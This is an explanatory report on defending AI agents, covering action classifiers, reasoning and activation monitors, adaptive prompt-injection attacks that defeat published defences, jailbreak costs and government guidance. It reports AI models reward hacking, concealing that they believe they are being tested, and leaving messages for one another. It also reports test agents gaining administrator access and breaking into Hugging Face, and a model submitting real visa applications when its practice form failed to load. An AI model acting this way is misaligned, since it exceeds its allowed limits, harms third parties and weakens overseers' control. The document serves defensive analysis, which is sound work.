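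A classifier can instead check what the agent is about to do. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether an action can go ahead, so the user doesn't have to approve it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This makes it harder for an attacker's web page to influence the classifier, and the agent's explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. If the agent tries to send passwords to an unknown website, the classifier can block the action whether the cause was an attack, a mistake or overreach. But the classifier can't always check where the agent got a detail. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job, for example, the classifier may be unable to check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

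Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. In Anthropic's tests, a fast check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reconsidered the flagged actions and reduced the false alarms to 0.4%, but it also cleared some dangerous actions, so the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

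In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

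### Monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity

Live monitoring means watching an agent while it works so that software or a person can intervene. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitors can look for mistakes, unauthorised actions and forbidden strategies, but that researchers still poorly understand how well many of these techniques work.

Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic worries that these monitors will become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

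Other monitors examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a particular pattern in them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking is accompanied by a clear internal signal, which probes can detect in real time. Such a probe could catch an agent that cheats without mentioning it. It would probably not help when a forged email deceives an agent, because the agent may process the false request just as it would a genuine one.

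Researchers can also translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They gave greater rewards for more accurate reconstructions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

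Some of Anthropic's live monitors already use tools that translate activations. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the study of 12 defences that Narisetty and colleagues cite, in which attackers adapted to each defence. The results varied somewhat with the type of defence:

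| Type of defence | Defences tested | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that emphasise the intended task or safety rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that attackers are not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

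MetaSecAlign allowed 2% of attacks in the standard version of AgentDojo, but 96% after the attackers adapted. Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attackers knew nothing about how it worked.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Participants collectively found a successful attack for every scenario in a selected set. An automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the original fixed attacks never succeeded.

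A fixed test set overstates protection because developers can tune a defence to the attacks in it, while real attackers can try others. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that stopped nearly every attack in public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. Testers can show that a defence is broken, but a good score may only mean that they didn't try hard enough.

The study gave attackers advantages that many would not have in practice. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters they could see the filter's confidence scores. Someone who emails a stranger's agent may not find out whether the attack worked. The percentages also come from different benchmarks, so they are a poor guide to which defence is best. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what an ordinary agent receives.

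Some newer results look much better but come from less demanding tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation in which no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, across 72 scenarios run ten times each. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode. Even without the added safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the test could show little about how much auto mode adds. The benefit was clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where an automatic reviewer was associated with a fall in the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

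Repeated testing seems to improve a filter. Apollo Research attacked auto mode and shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version would have caught.

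### Why a good filter can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are bad. A filter catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

- Bad actions flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Good actions flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The filter raises 10,094 alarms, and fewer than 1% are real. If an employee spent one minute on each, checking them all would take about 168 hours, and five bad actions would still get through.

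In general, if a fraction b of actions is bad, the filter catches a share s of them and it wrongly flags a share f of good actions, then the probability that an alarm is real is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

When bad actions are very rare, this probability depends mostly on f. For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the filter could flag only about one in 10,500 good actions. Auto mode has a lower false alarm rate than the example's filter but misses a larger share of bad actions. With 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses, the same million actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms and 83 real ones.

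The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system handles it. Auto mode gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. Auto mode prompts the user to take over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every alarm went to a person instead, that person would soon learn that almost all of them were false.

### Which actions should a person approve?

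The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for confirmation before an agent does something irreversible or high-stakes. A shop might require approval for a large refund, but not for looking up an order.

OpenAI's guidance focuses on the point where an attack would do damage. When ChatGPT detects that it may be about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Users can judge this request more easily than a request to approve an unfamiliar command, because it shows exactly what would be sent.

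### Why people approve without reading

Most approval requests are harmless, so people get used to saying yes. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to take an action, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. Some of these rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach, but they show that people will say no when a request seems worth considering.

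Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. Testers became less careful as they worked, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

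The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed. Combining their rejections with the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode works. We can learn little from the experiment about someone who sees only a few important requests a day.

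People also turn approval off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how approval also weakens gradually, as each click on "always allow" gives the agent a little more freedom that users rarely take back. Only two of the 21 agent systems examined had any way to narrow permissions again.

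### Can automation replace human judgement?

Wang and colleagues argue that people have to remain involved, because a model can't always infer what the user wants. They compared the safeguards in those 21 systems with the safeguards in research papers, as of April 2026:

| Safeguard | Systems using it | Papers studying it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that limit what the agent can reach | 16 of 21 | 4 |
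| Human approval while the agent works | 15 of 21 | 5 |
| Rules written by users or administrators | 14 of 21 | 13 |
| Labels for trusted and untrusted data | 0 of 21 | 8 |
| Automatic checks that actions match the user's intent | 0 of 21 | 5 |

The paper treats companies' choices as evidence that human involvement is more reliable than the automated alternatives. But a method's popularity is weak evidence that it works, and the paper did not test how well users make these decisions. Anthropic's experiment, published three months later, suggests that users make them badly when they face many.

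The last row is also out of date. By August 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users, and its classifier checks whether actions match what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues' argument still applies to ambiguous requests, since no reviewer can know a preference the user never expressed. They also warn that an attacker may be able to fool the reviewing model as well as the agent.

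One proposed compromise is to let software approve low-risk actions and ask a person about the rest. A research system called RTBAS did this and stopped every targeted attack in its tests, with a 2% loss in usefulness. None of the 21 systems had adopted it.

Some such compromise is unavoidable when agents work in parallel. If a user runs ten agents and each takes one action a minute, the user has to judge an action every six seconds. The agents also share information and influence one another, so an action may make sense only to someone who knows what the other agents have done. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval can then create an "illusion of oversight". A company may believe that its employees are checking the agents' actions when they are approving them without review.

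In auto mode, the classifier reviews a task when the main agent delegates it to a sub-agent, because the sub-agent will receive the task as if it came from the user. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did and adds a warning to the sub-agent's report if something looks wrong.

### What these measures add to hard limits

Hard limits mainly reduce how much damage a bad action can do, while training, filters and approval reduce how often bad actions happen. Consider again the shop whose agent makes a bad refund once in 1,000 cases and has access to £10,000:

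| Protection | Highest average loss per case |
|---|---|
| None | £10 |
| A filter that catches 83% of bad refunds | £1.70 |
| A £50 limit on each refund | 5p |
| Both | Less than 1p |

An attacker who learns to get past the filter every time still can't take more than £50 per refund. This is why OpenAI recommends designing agents on the assumption that some manipulation will succeed. It suggests giving an agent the same limits a company would place on a human employee in the same job.

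For some tasks, no hard limit can separate good actions from bad ones. Code can check who will receive a sales email, but not whether the email makes a false promise. It can stop a research agent from sending data out, but not from writing a misleading summary. Someone who asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code) may want it to delete only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent began deleting the shared copies too. A rule against all deletion would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the deletions the user wanted.

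In such cases, a deployer who doesn't want to narrow the agent's task has to rely on training, filters and human judgement. Backups can make some mistakes reversible. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the live systems a business runs on.

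## How do developers limit the misuse of agents that can attack?

Developers limit misuse mainly by controlling who can use a model's attack skills and for what. They can release a model to vetted defenders first, check who their customers are, filter requests, remove attack material from the training data, or delay a release. These measures have made the best-protected models harder to misuse. Most of the measures stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone can then download and run the model.

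### Vetted defenders first

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it judged that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It started Project Glasswing to let defenders repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic gave the model to large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

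The model found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers have patched both.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote that finding flaws had become so fast that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. A head start helps defenders less if patches are late, and each patch protects only the organisations that install it.

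Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. More members can secure more software, but access could also leak from any of them. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for one of three access levels that block fewer requests. The program covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and future models, so it turns Glasswing's temporary arrangement into a standing one.

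### Checking who is asking

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme makes defensive security work easier for approved users, but they still may not steal data, create malware or run unauthorised tests. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Participants include US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI also gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so they could test its capabilities and safeguards.

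OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to the model's system card. The model can therefore refuse a flagged user's request that it would answer for someone else.

Developers still have to watch the accounts they have approved, because knowing who opened an account does not show what that person will do with it or who is using it now. The NCSC found that some attackers had bought access to models from illegal resellers, and a criminal could also steal an approved user's login.

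### Passing risky requests to a weaker model

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. It gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, without the usual cyber safeguards, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with those safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that classifiers check Fable's traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told about the switch.

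A wrongly flagged user still gets a useful answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, but an attacker gets Opus 4.8's help too. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 was far ahead of both at skills such as exploit development. The classifiers therefore keep the public's access to attack skills at about the older model's level.

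Fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered a switch. The rate probably varies widely between teams, since a marketing team might never see a switch and a security team might see them all day. Anthropic had made the filters cautious so that it could release the model sooner.

A US government order took the model offline for part of June. When it returned, Anthropic published a list of the harms its cyber classifiers are and are not meant to prevent, along with a draft scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The next version, Fable 5.1, launched with fewer false alarms than Fable 5. But Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and Fable 5.1's filters still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Unless classifiers become more precise, defenders may lose some legitimate uses each time models get better at attacking.

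### How well do the filters hold?

AISI tests safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, a way past them that works for many different forbidden requests. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found one in every system it had tested, though the work had become much harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

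Those times are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI often found safeguards in other areas much easier to bypass, so a cyber filter of the same period may have held for less time. AISI also found that a model's general capability had almost no relationship to how well its safeguards resisted attack, explaining only about 10% of the variation. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work developers put into them.

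According to OpenAI's account of the tests on GPT-5.6, as summarised by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the model's launch in July 2026, some of them within hours. However, AISI had extensive access that an ordinary user would lack.

Fable 5 did better. In a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Outsiders cannot easily settle such disputes because a trick that produces one forbidden answer may fail on the next request.

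FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the safeguards on four leading models by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and costs among the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. An attacker can choose the least protected model that can do the job, so one developer's strong safeguards do little to prevent attacks that a competitor's model can also carry out.

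Even $14,000 may not deter an organised group, because a universal jailbreak is reusable. The cost per attack is $14 if the jailbreak works for 1,000 attacks, but $1,400 if the developer blocks it after ten. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. It therefore keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers', for 30 days.

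OpenAI trains its models to refuse misuse, and it also uses classifiers and investigates suspicious use afterwards. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers may catch some of the 8.5% that GPT-6 Astra didn't refuse, but an attacker who can keep rewording a request may still get one through.

### What filters cost defenders

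Filters can also block a victim's own investigation. After the break-in by OpenAI's test agents, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Fortune. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines.

Hugging Face gave the same reason for the switch in its original disclosure, and added that the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It described privacy as a second benefit, since the attack data and the credentials in it stayed on its systems.

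That benefit would remain even if the filters made no mistakes. The records of a break-in can contain working passwords, and a victim who sends those records to a hosted model leaves a copy with another company. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule helps the company catch attackers, but it also makes its strongest models less suitable for analyzing such records.

Programmes for verified defenders can solve part of the problem if a company joins before it needs help. Hugging Face advises organisations to prepare for an incident by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. It says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its advice is harder to follow for a small business than for a company that already has the hardware and staff to run a large model.

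### Removing attack material from training

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't rely on filters running on its own servers, so it has to change the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

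| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of that skill probably came from general training in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic believes happened with its own models.

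The removal may also have come too late to be fully effective. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more training added. Leaving attack material out of that added training would not erase what K3 had already learned.

The model remained good at ordinary programming. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. It is unclear whether the removal weakened its programming, because the only published comparison with the version trained without the removal is of their hacking scores.

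Developers can also filter a model's training data from the start. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering removed the abilities it targeted from open models that work with proteins and left others largely intact, but the effect did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further. Filtering may be harder for hacking than for biology, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also in ordinary programming material.

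### Why published weights weaken central limits

While a developer hosts a model, every request passes through its servers. Publishing the weights gives up that position:

| Limit | While the developer hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The developer chooses the users | Anyone can download a copy |
| Account checks | The developer can ban a user | A private copy needs no account |
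| Classifiers | They check every request | Users can run the model without them |
| Trained refusals | The developer can strengthen them | Users can train them away |
| Removed training material | The model lacks some knowledge | Users can try to train it back in |

A developer that finds a problem after publishing a model's weights can release a safer version, but it can't recall the old one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Safeguards did little to slow AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Licences offer little protection either. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence lets people modify and share the model, and its commercial conditions don't apply to internal use.

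Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra therefore include encrypting its checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Publishing a model also has benefits, as Hugging Face found. Organisations can keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs and continue using it even if its developer withdraws it. Researchers can study how it works, as AISI does in some of its own safety research.

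How long closed models can protect the public depends on how far open models trail them. In July 2026, AISI measured a seven-month gap on its simulated networks. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

Later that month, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. NIST says K3's overall score was less certain than the others because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best answers. Since Opus 4.8 answers the cyber requests that Fable's filters catch instead of Fable, a model trained on Fable's answers would learn less about hacking than about other subjects.

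If so, filters on closed models also slow the spread of attack skills to open ones. But this explanation depends on an accusation that may be wrong. Any such protection may also be brief. K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's test, and K3.1 Pro, which came about three months later, scored 81%.

### Is it worth holding back?

AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when criminals can use it. Developers can lengthen this period by restricting access to a finished model. They can also try to lengthen it by training their next model later.

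In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pausing release keeps criminals from using a model that already exists. Delaying training also postpones the risk that someone steals the next model or that its agents break out during testing.

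The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect may be this small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay. The estimate comes from a model of future progress and could be well off. The delay could still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own security, since six weeks is long enough to repair a badly designed test environment.

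For everyone else, the value of extra time depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose they repair half of the remaining serious flaws every h months. After a head start of t months, the share still unrepaired is

(1/2)^(t/h)

With invented repair rates, the formula gives these results:

| Head start | Time to repair half the remaining flaws | Share still unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 40% |
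| 7 months | 3 months | 20% |
| 7 months and 3 days | 3 months | 19% |
| 7 months | 2 months | 9% |

Three extra days make almost no difference, while faster repairs cut the remaining flaws by more than half. Real defenders would do worse than this because new software keeps adding flaws.

One company's delay would achieve more if its competitors also waited. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its systems could pass each limit, and the limits would change over time.

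Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that all the developers accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and argued that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This objection is especially strong for hacking, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at writing exploits without making it better at predicting text, so a model could become a much more dangerous attacker while staying within the limit.

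In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. Against cyberattacks, resilience would include installing patches faster, keeping backups and detecting intruders early. These measures work whether the attacker uses a jailbroken commercial model, a stolen one or an open one.

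The evidence from 2026 mostly supports putting more effort into resilience. Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than people could repair them, and most of the attacks the NCSC has seen could have been prevented by long-established security practices that many organisations had still not adopted. But a few more months will help these organisations only if somebody also gives them the money or staff to do the work, or legally requires them to do it.

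## What safeguards are developers and deployers expected to adopt?

Governments and industry bodies want developers and deployers to give agents narrow access, isolate them, log what they do, require human approval for serious actions, and make sure they can be stopped quickly. Almost all of this is advice. The laws apply mainly to the largest developers, and the American ones require an incident report only in extreme cases.

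### The main guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance that it had written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the full text. It addresses governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies, with separate advice for those who design agents, sell them and run them. It sorts the risks into five categories:

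| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and can then approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure | A support agent relies on a permission that the system checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted | An agent told to keep a server running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
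| Structural | A failure spreads through connected parts | One agent invents a fact and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and the logs don't show which one erred |

The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, keeps this advice. Companies already sell agents that go well beyond these limits, such as personal agents that read their users' email and spend their users' money.

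The Frontier Model Forum brief followed in June and addresses developers, deployers, tool providers and users. It recommends many of the same limits as the allied agencies, but gives more weight to how much those limits reduce an agent's usefulness. The agencies tell organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The difference may be partly because the Forum's members sell agents.

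The NCSC's interim advice of August starts a step earlier, with the question of how much autonomy a system needs at all.

In October, after the summer's incidents, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is aimed at training and testing. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It calls AI "super intelligence", now the US government's preferred term. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the practices are meant especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

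The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Actions that result from prompt injection or a planted backdoor do not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

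In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed that month. A model in a test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. Ordinary definitions of a cyber incident don't fit the case well, because nobody had hacked the model and it had not broken into anything.

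### Where the documents agree

| Safeguard | Australian Signals Directorate and allies, May | Frontier Model Forum, June | NIST, NSA and CISA, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | Minimum access, with credentials that expire | Only the data and actions the task strictly needs | Minimum access, with a list of permitted network addresses where possible |
| Isolation | Separate high-risk agents from other systems | Sandboxes and network limits | Single-use machines and no unintended channels between agents |
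| Agent identity | A unique cryptographic identity for each agent | An open research question | Established credential management |
| Logging | Comprehensive logs that agents cannot alter | Audit logs where appropriate | Tamper-resistant logs, kept as evidence |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | Before irreversible or high-stakes actions | Executives take part in decisions to pause or restart work |
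| Shutdown | Ways to interrupt an agent and undo its actions | Users can redirect an agent or take over | Rapid termination, partly automatic |
| Testing | Attack tests before and after deployment | Attack tests, though standard benchmarks are lacking | People and AI test the controls first, with outside auditors |
| Incident reporting | Response plans, but no report to government | Nothing | Reports to affected parties, government and the public |

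The three documents are most alike on narrow access, isolation and logging, and differ most on reporting. The Forum's brief and the May guidance came out before the Hugging Face break-in, and the October practices came out three months after it.

The October practices also address failures that had just happened. Under them, developers should state the limits of a task explicitly, which AISI had not done in its July test. Developers should also find and restrict the places where agents could leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's agents had done, and verify containment before resuming work.

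By their definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident on 26 June, when its test agents gained administrator access to the package service. If the practices had existed and OpenAI had followed them, the government would have learned of the problem about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI might also not have restarted the tests on 7 July.

Some of the October advice conflicts with how developers work. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the document warns against relying only on AI to monitor and restrain the models in a test. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress the same month that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read. Critics quoted by Johnson want developers to use established security firms as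 auditors, not only small non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research.

This guidance does little about misuse, so a company could follow everything in the table and still sell a capable agent to a criminal. The Forum explicitly leaves out criminals who use agents to attack others, and the October definition excludes actions that the agent's operator directed.

It also leaves open who should do what when several companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. If a deployer's agent damages a third company through a faulty tool, each company may wait for another to investigate.

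### Faster containment

A second group of documents contains advice for organisations that agents may attack. Eddy reports that in December 2026 CISA urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation, which means deciding before an attack who may shut something down, so that staff don't have to seek approval during one.

The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. It also cites another firm's finding that data theft began within 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated. If a company needs an hour to approve disconnecting a server, the average intruder will already have been in a second system for half an hour.

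The FBI recommends deciding in advance which protections run automatically, who can act without waiting, and which decisions only the person responsible for the service can make. It suggests starting with two protections on one service, such as a limit on repeated requests and a way to end a user's session. After each test, staff check that customers can still do ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill.

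That last check matters because most alarms about rare events are false. Many mistakes are tolerable in an automatic rule that logs one user out, but very few are tolerable in one that takes a hospital's records offline. The FBI's approach leaves that choice to people but has them make it when they have time to think.

### A coding agent in a company's repository

Suppose a software company wants an agent to fix bugs in one of its products. The agent has to read the code, change it and run tests. Customers also submit bug reports, so the agent will read text from strangers. The shared advice could lead to these settings:

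| Permission | What the company allows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | One repository | The agent has its own identity, so the logs separate its actions from employees' |
| Read bug reports | Yes, as untrusted text | Nothing in a report can widen the agent's permissions |
| Change code | Only in a separate copy, called a branch | The server rejects changes to the main version |
| Run code | In a virtual machine that the company deletes after each task | Staff test the machine's limits before first use and after each model upgrade |
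| Use the network | Approved software packages only, from a store with no internet connection of its own | A gateway blocks and records all other requests |
| Hold credentials | One token, which opens this repository and expires after an hour | An automatic scan looks for other passwords in the code |
| Merge or release code | No | An employee reviews each change and merges it |
| Change its own permissions, the tests or the logs | No | The logs go to a system that the agent cannot write to |

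The company also needs a rule for stopping the agent. If the agent repeatedly tries to reach a blocked address, software could revoke its token and freeze the virtual machine to preserve the evidence. The engineer on call can do the same without asking anyone. A named manager decides when to restart the agent, after someone has found the cause and checked that the same route is closed.

The company could introduce these permissions in stages, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. For the first month the agent might only read code and suggest repairs. If its suggestions are good and the logs contain nothing unusual, it can start writing branches.

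These settings would stop a hijacked agent from publishing the company's code or releasing a change by itself, but a reviewer could still merge a subtle flaw. People approve most of what they see, so the company should keep the number of reviews low enough for someone to do them properly, and require a second reviewer for code that handles logins or payments.

It is also doubtful that this task is low-risk. If thousands of customers install the product, a bad change could harm all of them. A company following the May guidance strictly would start the agent on an internal tool instead of this repository. Many companies will ignore that advice because they most want help with their most valuable code.

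No law specifically requires most of these settings, but ordinary legal duties still apply. Under the EU's data protection law, a company generally has to report a leak of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours, whether an agent or an employee caused it. In the US, operators of critical infrastructure are waiting for rules under a federal law on reporting cyber incidents. Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) describes key details as still uncertain.

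### When must a developer report an incident?

| Rule | Whom it covers | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
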